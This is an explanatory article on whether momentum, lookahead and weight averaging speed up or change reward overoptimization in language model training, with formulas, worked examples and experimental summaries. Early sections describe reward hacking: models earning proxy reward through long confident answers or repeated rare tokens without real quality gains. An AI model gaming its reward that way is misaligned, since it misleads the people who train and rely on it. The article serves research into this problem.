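# How momentum, lookahead and weight averaging affect reward overoptimization

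## Proxy rewards and the optimizer steps in question

Reward overoptimization is a failure in language model training in which a model's score on an imperfect measure of quality keeps rising after its true quality has started to fall. The imperfect measure is called the proxy reward. It is usually the output of a second neural network that imitates human judgement, or the verdict of another AI model acting as judge. True quality is hard to measure at scale, so experimenters approximate it with a gold reward, a score they trust more than the proxy and use to evaluate the model but not to train it. The two scores tend to rise together early in training and diverge later.

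*Over Optimization*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model really has become better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy doesn't quite match the intended goal. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's output. Repeating rare tokens is a clear case of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a specific flaw in the proxy. Overoptimization also includes more gradual drift.

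Training makes many small changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the optimizer is the rule that computes each change. Some optimizers extrapolate, moving the weights further in their recent direction than the current gradient alone would. Others average the weights across steps, which keeps them closer to their earlier values. Extrapolation may hasten overoptimization and averaging may delay it, but no published experiment appears to test this directly by changing only momentum and plotting gold reward against proxy reward. The evidence therefore has to come from related questions.

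### From human preferences to a training objective

The classic source of a proxy reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on the InstructGPT models, set out the procedure in three steps. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model: a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). For each pair in which a person preferred y⁺ to y⁻, training lowers the loss

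−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is σ of the difference between their rewards.

The resulting score only roughly predicts human preferences. When the InstructGPT team split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, the models predicted the held-out group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers whose data they were trained on. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so part of the error comes from disagreement among people. The next step of training still raises the score, even where it is wrong.

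That step trains the language model itself. Seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses to a prompt, the model is a policy, and training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The expectation is the average proxy reward of the policy's responses. KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to responses that π_ref would rarely give. The reference policy π_ref, or anchor, is usually the model at the start of this stage, and λ sets how strongly moving away from it is penalized. The InstructGPT team added the penalty to limit overoptimization. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

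The team maximized the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored higher than expected. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set ratio in one round.

The objective also has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ )

If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities is e^(1/λ) times what it was under π_ref. This factor is about 7 at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Neither the learning rate nor the momentum coefficient appears in the formula, so if training ran all the way to this solution, the choice of optimizer would affect only the path and the time taken. Real runs usually stop before reaching it, and a neural network may be unable to represent it exactly, so the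 optimizer can still affect where a run ends. Moving the anchor during training, by contrast, changes π_ref and therefore the solution itself.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to get direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = λ log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + λ log Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses and is far too expensive to compute. The Bradley-Terry model, however, needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

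−log σ( λ log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − λ log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

DPO replaces the reward model's score with an implicit reward, the scaled log-ratio λ log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]. Each step raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and never samples from the policy during training. Lambert notes that such methods are still prone to overoptimization.

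Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks whether a response is correct. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It therefore doesn't need the separate value network that PPO uses.

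### Steps that extrapolate

Let L be the loss, here the negative of whatever objective training maximizes. Let θₜ be the weights after t steps and gₜ the gradient of L at θₜ, which in practice is a noisy estimate from a batch of data. Gradient descent moves against the gradient:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

The learning rate η sets the length of the step, and nothing carries over from one step to the next. Heavy-ball momentum, which goes back to Boris Polyak in 1964, adds a velocity v. In the notation of Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, with η for the learning rate:

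vₜ₊₁ = μ vₜ − η gₜ
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ₊₁

Since the velocity is the last displacement, each momentum step equals a gradient step plus an extrapolation term, μ(θₜ − θₜ₋₁), which is a fraction μ of the previous step.

If the gradient stays constant at g, the velocity builds up as −ηg(1 + μ + μ² + …), which tends to −ηg/(1 − μ). Grosse (2021), in *Lecture 9* of a course on neural network training, calls this limit the terminal velocity and η/(1 − μ) the effective learning rate. At μ = 0.9, each step is eventually ten times as long as a plain gradient descent step with the same η, and at μ = 0.99 a hundred times. The approximation requires the gradient to change little while the velocity builds up, as *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (2020) states.

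Many implementations use a normalized form instead, an exponential moving average (EMA) of gradients:

mₜ₊₁ = μ mₜ + (1 − μ) gₜ
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η mₜ₊₁

With normalized momentum, m tends to g under a constant gradient, so the long-run step is ηg, the same as without momentum. A normalized run at learning rate η is equivalent to a heavy-ball run at η(1 − μ). Two papers that both report "momentum 0.9" at the same learning rate may therefore use steps that differ tenfold. Similarly, if raising heavy-ball momentum from 0 to 0.9 at fixed η makes gold reward peak in a tenth of the steps, raising the learning rate instead would probably have had the same effect.

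Comparing momentum coefficients μ at the same learning rate η has misled people before, because the effective learning rate η/(1 − μ) rises with μ. *When and Why Momentum Accelerates SGD* (2023) attributes an earlier finding, that momentum helped at small learning rates and hurt at large ones, to these unequal effective rates. When the effective rate was held equal, runs with different μ performed almost the same below a threshold rate. Above it, high momentum brought a benefit that rescaling the learning rate could not reproduce.

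Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) uses the normalized form, with μ = 0.9 by default. It also divides m by 1 − μᵗ, to correct for the average starting at zero, and divides each coordinate of the step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The second division largely cancels the size of the gradient, so η roughly caps how far any weight moves in one step. Adam and its variant AdamW are the common choices in RLVR, so "momentum" there usually means a gradient EMA.

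A gradient EMA belongs with the extrapolative steps, even though it is called an average. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe it as reallocating each gradient's contribution over time, across the current update and later ones. Gradients shrink as the weights near an optimum, but the average still contains earlier, larger gradients, so the step is longer than the current gradient would make it.

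Momentum reduces the noise in a run less than its effect on single updates suggests. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the case of independent Gaussian noise around a constant gradient. Normalized momentum multiplies the variance of a single update by (1 − μ)/(1 + μ), which is 1/19 at μ = 0.9. But successive updates include noise from the same past gradients, so after many steps the variance of the weights is nearly what it would have been without momentum.

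Nesterov momentum differs from heavy-ball momentum in one place. It evaluates the gradient at the point to which the velocity is about to carry the weights:

vₜ₊₁ = μ vₜ − η ∇L(θₜ + μ vₜ)
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ₊₁

Nesterov's method computes the gradient at the point where the current velocity would carry the parameters, so it corrects an overshoot one step earlier than heavy-ball momentum does. Sutskever and colleagues showed that, along a direction of curvature h, it is equivalent to heavy-ball momentum with the coefficient μ replaced by μ(1 − ηh), where η is the learning rate. The two methods are nearly identical when ηh is tiny, so they should differ noticeably only at fairly large learning rates.

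The last extrapolative step works on saved models. Given an earlier checkpoint θ_A and a later one θ_B, form

θ(α) = θ_A + α(θ_B − θ_A)

With α between 0 and 1, the result lies between the checkpoints, which is interpolation, a form of averaging; with α above 1, it lies beyond θ_B. In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) built this into training for control and game-playing tasks, treating a whole round of PPO as one step that α shortens or lengthens. They argue for α above 1 because a conservative round can give a reliable estimate of a direction, and the parameters may then move further in that direction than the round moved them.

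### Steps that average

An EMA of weights keeps a second copy of the model, θ̄, that trails the first:

θ̄ₜ₊₁ = (1 − τ) θ̄ₜ + τ θₜ₊₁

τ is the share of new weights mixed into the averaged copy at each step, and is commonly set between 0.0001 and 0.1. *Exponential weight averaging as damped harmonic motion* (Patsenker, Li and Kluger, 2023) describes the copy as a particle on a spring, drawn towards the current weights. If the weights move at a steady pace, the copy lags them by (1 − τ)/τ steps, which is 9 steps at τ = 0.1 and 999 at τ = 0.001.

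The effect of the averaged copy depends on how it is used. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, kept it outside the training loop, so it didn't affect the run and only gave them another model to evaluate. In their image-classification experiments, the averaged model had less noise in its weights and generalized better. Periodically restarting training from the averaged weights brought no benefit, because noisy updates soon took over again. In RLHF, the copy can also serve as a moving anchor for the KL penalty, in which case it does affect the run.

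The word "lookahead" is a trap here. Nesterov's method looks ahead and extrapolates. The Lookahead optimizer, which Zhang, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *Lookahead Optimizer*, proposed, is an averaging method. It takes k ordinary steps with a set of fast weights, starting from slow weights φ and arriving at θ_k. It then moves the slow weights only part of the way,

φ ← φ + α(θ_k − φ), with α between 0 and 1,

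and resets the fast weights to φ before the next k steps. Typical values are k = 5 and α = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues showed that the slow weights are an exponential moving average of the points at which the successive fast runs end. Unlike a copy kept outside the loop, this average changes the training run. On a noiseless quadratic loss they found that wrapping heavy-ball momentum in Lookahead speeds convergence when the momentum oscillates and slows it slightly when it does not.

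### A worked example

This example uses a single weight θ with loss L(θ) = ½θ², so the gradient is θ and the optimum is 0. Training starts at θ = 1 with η = 0.1, μ = 0.9 and no noise. The weight EMA averages the weights from the gradient-descent run, with τ = 0.1. Lookahead uses gradient descent as its inner optimizer, with k = 5 and α = 0.5. The gradient EMA starts at zero and omits Adam's bias correction.

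| Step | Gradient descent | Heavy-ball | Nesterov | Gradient EMA | Weight EMA | Lookahead (slow weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.590 | −0.029 | 0.084 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.795 |
| 10 | 0.349 | −0.589 | −0.350 | 0.621 | 0.697 | 0.632 |
| 15 | 0.206 | 0.052 | −0.022 | 0.349 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.345 | 0.123 | 0.118 | 0.365 | 0.400 |

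Gradient descent closes a tenth of the remaining distance at every step and never crosses the optimum. Heavy-ball momentum passes the optimum within five steps, overshoots to −0.604 at step 9, and then turns back. According to Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works*, the weight oscillates on a quadratic once μ exceeds (1 − √(ηh))², which is about 0.47 here, with h = 1. Nesterov momentum also overshoots, but only to about −0.35. The rule of thumb about effective learning rates fails here because the gradient changes too fast for the velocity to settle. The rule would equate the heavy-ball run with gradient descent at η = 1, which lands exactly on the optimum in one step.

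The weight EMA lags behind the run it averages. After ten steps it has covered 30% of the distance to the optimum, against 65% for gradient descent. When applied to the heavy-ball run, the same average never crosses zero in these twenty steps. At step 9 it is still at 0.334, while the run is at −0.604. Extrapolating from two checkpoints moves ahead of the run. From the gradient-descent values at steps 0 and 5, α = 1.5 gives 0.386, which gradient descent would need about four more steps to reach, and α = 3 gives −0.229, which is past the optimum.

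Now suppose the proxy objective has its optimum at θ = 0 and gold reward peaks earlier on the way, at θ = 0.3. Heavy-ball momentum passes the gold peak between steps 3 and 4, gradient descent between steps 11 and 12, and the weight EMA between steps 22 and 23. A comparison at step 10 would strongly favor gradient descent, which is 0.05 from the peak, while the weight EMA is 0.40 short of it and heavy-ball momentum is 0.89 beyond it. Yet each method passes through the same best point, because a single weight has only one path from 1 to 0. The methods can differ only in how fast they move along that path and where they are at the time of comparison.

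### What an optimizer could change

Optimizers can take different paths through a language model's billions of weights as they raise the proxy reward, and the choice of path could affect overoptimization. These paths are usually compared with the gold-KL curve, which plots gold reward against KL divergence from the starting model. The horizontal axis shows how far the policy has moved, not how many steps it took.

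The choice of optimizer could change only the speed of training, so that two runs trace the same curve of gold reward against KL but one reaches each point in fewer steps. Gold reward in the faster run would peak earlier, at the same KL and the same height, and stopping that run earlier would remove the whole difference.

Momentum, lookahead or weight averaging could change the curve of gold reward against KL. Two runs at equal KL would then have different gold rewards, because they have moved equally far from the starting model but changed its behaviour in different ways. This is the effect that could alter the best quality a given proxy reward allows. Weight averaging might produce it even when the underlying run is unchanged, since the mean of points along a bent path generally lies off the path.

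The method could instead leave the curve unchanged but move the point along it where the run, or the model taken from it, ends up. Momentum can carry the policy past the regularized optimum, an average can lag behind the current policy, or a moving anchor can shift the optimum itself. A changed stopping point is easily mistaken for a better curve. For example, an averaged model may beat the final checkpoint on gold reward when an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary run would have done just as well.

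## Measured overoptimization curves and what a fair comparison needs

Most of what researchers know about the shape of the gold-KL curve comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the proxy and gold scores during training. This design does not capture any mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

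### The shape of the curve

Gold reward rose and then fell while proxy reward kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward under reinforcement learning with

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where R is the gain over the starting model and a and b are constants for a given proxy. The derivative is a − b − b ln d, so gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d. Because the ratio a/b sits in an exponent, a modest improvement in the proxy can move the peak a long way. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, gold reward peaks at a KL of about 20 with a gain of 1.79. Lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak to a KL of about 106 and raises the gain to 3.09. In the actual runs a single value of a suited every size of proxy, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies gave later and higher peaks.

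The formula is an empirical fit, which Gao and colleagues chose because it predicted better than the alternatives they tried. They note that its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting model.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Gold reward fitted a different formula from PPO's, d(a − b d), with its own constants, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although PPO reached a higher gold peak. The optimization method can therefore change the highest gold reward obtained from a fixed proxy, though switching from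 sampling to reinforcement learning is a far bigger change than adjusting momentum.

There may also be a ceiling that no optimizer can pass. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze a simplified model in which the gold rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within a KL budget K, and knows about quality only through M comparisons, can gain at most

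σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds for every such policy, whatever procedure produced it. An optimizer could still determine how close a run comes to the ceiling. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold gain grew roughly as √(ln M), as the theory predicts. That is slow growth: 500 times as many comparisons increase √(ln M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train policies, so their experiments can't show what a path through weight space does.

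### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO experiments with different values of the KL weight λ. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL but did not change the gold reward at any given KL, so its effect on gold reward was like that of early stopping.

At the same KL, penalized runs had higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but the same gold reward, so the two kinds of run had produced different policies. One possible explanation is that penalized runs take more steps to reach a given KL, as Lambert notes they can, and that the extra steps find more ways to raise the proxy reward without raising the gold reward. If so, a run's path affects at least how much proxy reward it gets per unit of KL.

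It's unclear how general this result is. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, but Gao and colleagues measured no such improvement. They used mostly default PPO settings and warn that their finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

A newer experiment is loosely consistent with the early-stopping interpretation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO to train models to write stories, with an AI judge comparing fresh pairs of responses from the current policy. They used a separate 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard and converted its verdicts to Elo ratings, which are computed from pairwise results. As they lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.002, the highest gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, and the KL recorded at that rating rose from about 0.06 to 0.89. The heavily penalized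 runs had probably not moved far enough to reach a peak. Raychev and colleagues caution that earlier processing had smoothed the KL values, and some came out negative, so the data don't establish an exact gold-KL curve.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that standard, offline DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries. In place of gold reward, they used a win rate, defined as how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset over 256 held-out posts. They trained at seven KL budgets, each set by a different value of λ.

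The experiments covered three losses. Let x be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. DPO uses −log σ(x), which keeps falling as x grows. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses (x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses max(0, 1 − x), which is zero once x reaches 1.

With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO reached lower KL at the same λ and overoptimized less, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The smallest model moved much further from its starting point than the others and began to deteriorate almost immediately.

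With the wider KL budgets, quality peaked after only 25% of one pass through the data, then declined. At the batch size of 128, a full pass takes about 720 steps, so the best checkpoint came roughly 180 steps into training, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. All the runs used RMSProp, which rescales gradients much as Adam does but has no momentum in its standard form. Overoptimization therefore doesn't seem to require momentum, though momentum may affect its timing.

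The formula from the PPO experiments fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data don't establish the logarithmic form. With 256 posts, each win rate near 50% also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that many policies can minimize the DPO loss. The loss depends only on the responses in the data, which are a tiny share of all possible responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives each the same probability, and the data contain two conflicting judgements, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other preferring y₂ to y₁. The loss is then lowest whenever y₁ and y₂ are equally likely. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) achieve this, but so do (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), which would make the policy nearly always give the response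 that nobody has judged. When many policies share the lowest loss, the one a run reaches depends on its starting point and the path it takes, so the optimizer could affect quality.

The same thing happened in a toy experiment with a small recurrent network, a tree of possible action sequences and a single preference pair, where training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences that weren't in the data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of coverage. Its method trains several policies on separate parts of the data and combines them pessimistically, favoring responses on which they agree. For a simplified setting, the paper proves a guarantee that requires the data to cover only a single policy well, whereas guarantees for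 DPO require good coverage of all policies.

Some researchers distinguish the trouble with DPO from reward overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as overfitting to the training dataset. In RLHF, by this account, the policy explores and produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model scores them too highly. DPO never uses a reward model to score new responses, so this can't occur.

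Their measurements support the account of RLHF. They sorted the responses from PPO training by whether every token was plausible given the reward model's training data. Over three random seeds, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons between plausible responses, but on only 58% to 62% of the rest. The description of DPO as overfitting is less convincing, because quality in the summarization experiments fell during the first pass, before training repeated any pair.

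The distinction still matters for evidence about optimizers. In PPO, the optimizer's path determines which responses the reward model scores. In offline DPO, the data are fixed, so the path can affect only which of many low-loss policies the run reaches. An effect of momentum or averaging in one setting may therefore not carry over to the other. Online DPO, as Raychev and colleagues used it, is closer to PPO in this respect because the judge keeps scoring new responses.

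### Two optimizers on one curve

The curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4 peaks at d = 4.48, where the gold reward is 1.79. On this curve, hypothetical optimizer A raises d by 0.1 per step and optimizer B raises it by 0.2. Steady growth in d is realistic, since Gao and colleagues found that KL grew approximately with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. Adding heavy-ball momentum of μ = 0.5 without changing the learning rate could alone produce this difference between the optimizers, because it doubles the effective learning rate.

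| Step | KL, optimizer A | Gold, optimizer A | KL, optimizer B | Gold, optimizer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.45 | 16 | 1.78 |
| 30 | 9 | 1.68 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 40 | 16 | 1.78 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 60 | 36 | 1.70 | 144 | 0.07 |

Optimizers A and B follow exactly the same curve of gold reward against KL, with identical gold rewards at a KL of 4, 16 or 36. B reaches the peak around step 22 and A around step 45, so B has the higher gold reward until just after step 30 and the lower one after that. An experimenter who stopped at step 10 would conclude that B improves quality, while one who stopped at step 40 would conclude that it causes overoptimization.

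Rankings reverse this way in real training. Raychev and colleagues compared two judges of the same size, one specially trained for the task and one off the shelf. Both wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The policy trained with the specially trained judge reached a peak gold rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge was at 542. The runs differed in their judge rather than their optimizer, so they need not have followed the same curve, but comparing the final models would have been just as misleading.

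### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test compares optimizers at equal KL and at equal proxy reward, as well as at equal numbers of steps. If a gap in gold reward at equal steps vanishes at equal KL, the optimizers differ in speed. If the gap remains both at equal KL and at equal proxy reward, that is good evidence that one of them has changed the overoptimization curve. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues took a similar approach. They did 22 training runs with various methods and settings, measured reward and KL every 100 steps, and compared the resulting curves, reasoning that slightly higher reward at much higher KL is not necessarily desirable.

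Comparing runs at equal KL can give a different answer from comparing them at equal proxy reward. In the PPO experiments with a KL penalty, penalized and unpenalized runs had the same gold reward at equal KL. At equal proxy reward, the unpenalized run is further along the shared curve of gold reward against KL, so its gold reward is higher before the peak and lower after it. Both comparisons are valid, and reporting only one leaves out part of the result.

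Each optimizer also needs its own learning rate. In the two-speed example, halving B's learning rate would turn it into A. Choosing the rate that gives the highest proxy reward after a fixed number of steps favors fast runs, which may be well past their gold peak. Trying several rates for each optimizer and plotting all the curves is safer. If the curves with and without momentum coincide, momentum has had no effect that a different learning rate couldn't produce.

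Several random seeds are necessary because the top of the curve is flat. In the example, gold reward stays within about 6% of its maximum from a KL of 9 to a KL of 36, so a little noise can move the apparent peak a long way. Noise also inflates the peak's apparent height, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. If both runs save checkpoints equally often, this inflates the slower optimizer's peak more. A spends about 30 steps within that range and B only 15, so A gets twice as many chances at a lucky score. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes this bias. Repeating only the evaluation doesn't replace repeating the training. Raychev and colleagues' error ranges, for instance, cover the sampling of comparisons but not the variation between training runs.

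The gold measure also needs checking. In one of the story-writing settings, 94% of the outputs from the best-rated checkpoint began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a different AI judge compare policies trained with two kinds of judge, and the policies that usually did better under the gold judge won only 42 of 80 comparisons. An optimizer that appears to raise the curve under one gold model may just produce outputs that this particular model scores highly.

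### Why KL is an imperfect yardstick

Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase KL without affecting either proxy or gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. They therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between different methods. This matters particularly for weight averaging, because if averaging removes random movement that had increased KL without affecting reward, the averaged model will look better on a gold-KL plot even though its answers are no better. A comparison at equal KL should therefore also report the actual gold rewards.

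KL also doesn't show whether a policy has left the region where its proxy is reliable, so two policies at the same KL can differ greatly in how far their proxy rewards can be trusted. Dai and colleagues compared ordinary KL penalties with their own method, which penalizes tokens that are implausible given the reward model's training data. With their method, gold reward kept rising at KL values where runs with a KL penalty had already begun to overoptimize.

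Rare but extreme errors in the proxy are worse still. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where very large errors are not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the reference policy has a one-in-a-million probability of giving a worthless response, and the proxy mistakenly awards that response 1,000 points. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 points to the average proxy reward but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.08.

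KL doesn't always increase steadily during a run, either. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the policy trained with standard RLHF moved too far from the reference and then came part of the way back, so its plot of reward against KL formed a hook. Such a run passes the same KL twice with different rewards, and stopping at a chosen KL may end it too soon. Because momentum can make weights overshoot, a comparison that matches runs on KL should state whether it uses the first or second crossing.

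One can sum the KL over all the tokens of a response, as the original DPO paper did, or average it per token. With the sum, a policy that writes longer answers will tend to have a higher KL even if it has changed no more per token. Proxy reward avoids these problems, but it is harder to use with offline DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that, within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Matching offline DPO runs on training loss would therefore not show that they had reached a comparable point.

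## Exact calculation in a small model: one path, different speeds

Measuring gold-KL curves takes many training runs, and the resulting curves are all noisy. In a small enough model, one can calculate the whole curve exactly and see whether the optimizer changes it.

*When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* analyzes such a model. Wang and colleagues treat training as a bandit, a problem in which the learner makes one choice and receives its reward at once. The choice here is a complete response to a single prompt. The policy has a separate adjustable number θ(y), called a logit, for every possible response y, and

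π(y) = exp θ(y) / Σ exp θ(y′)

where the sum runs over all responses. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore leaves the policy unchanged. Training maximizes the usual KL-regularized objective with a fixed anchor.

The ordinary gradient moves each logit in proportion to the probability of its response, so the logits of rare responses hardly move. Wang and colleagues use the natural policy gradient instead. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's distribution reacts to each change in the logits. The probabilities cancel, and apart from a constant shared by all responses the update direction is

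n(y) = r(y) − λ [ θ(y) − log π_ref(y) ]

PPO and GRPO don't compute this direction, but they share its aim of limiting how far the distribution moves in one update.

### Why every step stays on one line

The direction n is zero at θ* = log π_ref + r/λ, which is the exact solution of the regularized objective written in logits. Substituting θ* into the formula gives

n = λ(θ* − θ)

The natural gradient always points straight at the optimum, and its length is proportional to the remaining distance. Without momentum, each step multiplies that distance by 1 − ηλ, as gradient descent did in the single-weight example, with λ in place of the curvature.

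Momentum replaces n with a running average, here in the normalized form with Adam's bias correction. Suppose that every iterate up to step t lies on the straight line from the starting logits θ₀ to θ*. All the natural gradients so far are then parallel to that line, and so is any average of them, so the next iterate lies on the line too. Since the starting point is on it, every later point is as well. Writing fₜ for the fraction of the original distance that remains,

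θₜ − θ* = fₜ (θ₀ − θ*)
fₜ₊₁ = fₜ − ηλ × (weighted average of f₀, …, fₜ)

with f₀ = 1. The weights in the average are those that momentum gives to past gradients. The sequence f depends on η, λ and μ but not on the rewards or the number of responses. The argument works equally well for Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient at another point on the same line.

### How much momentum speeds up training

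As long as f is positive and falling, a larger μ gives more weight to its older, larger values and so lengthens the step. The objective rises all the way along the line to θ*, so a run with less distance left has a higher objective. Wang and colleagues turn this into a theorem: if 0 < ηλ < 1, then after any fixed number of steps from two upwards, the objective strictly increases with μ throughout the range

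0 ≤ μ ≤ ( (1 − ηλ) / (1 + ηλ) )²

The upper limit keeps the run from overshooting. Late in training, when the bias correction has faded, the ratio q between successive values of f satisfies

q² − [ 1 + μ − ηλ(1 − μ) ] q + μ = 0

This equation has real solutions only up to the limit. Above it the solutions are complex, so f oscillates through zero. The limit is the oscillation threshold that Goh gives for heavy-ball momentum, rewritten for the normalized form.

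At the limit, q = √μ = (1 − ηλ)/(1 + ηλ). For small ηλ this is about 1 − 2ηλ, compared with 1 − ηλ without momentum, so momentum that never overshoots can at most roughly double the long-run rate of approach. The benefit takes time to build up because the first step is the same with and without momentum, and while the gradient has barely shrunk, an average of past gradients is nearly equal to the current one.

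### When sampling noise hides the gain

Real training estimates the gradient from sampled responses, which adds noise. Wang and colleagues compare independent runs with and without momentum as they shrink the learning rate η, keeping the product of learning rate and number of steps fixed. The standard deviation of the difference in final objectives is proportional to √(η/B), where B is the number of responses sampled per step. At a fixed momentum coefficient μ, the expected gain from momentum is roughly proportional to ημ/(1 − μ). Cutting the learning rate to a quarter therefore cuts the gain to about a quarter but only halves the noise. As the learning rate approaches zero, the probability that the run with momentum reaches the better final objective approaches one half.

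Momentum averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − μ) steps, and each step moves the logits a distance proportional to η. The averaged gradients therefore come from a stretch of the line whose length is proportional to η/(1 − μ). When that stretch is short, old gradients hardly differ from the current one, so averaging them has almost no effect. If μ rises as η falls, so that η/(1 − μ) stays constant, the old gradients still differ from the current one. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected gain then tends to a positive constant, provided η/(1 − μ) is at most 1/(4λ), and that the probability that momentum does better tends to one.

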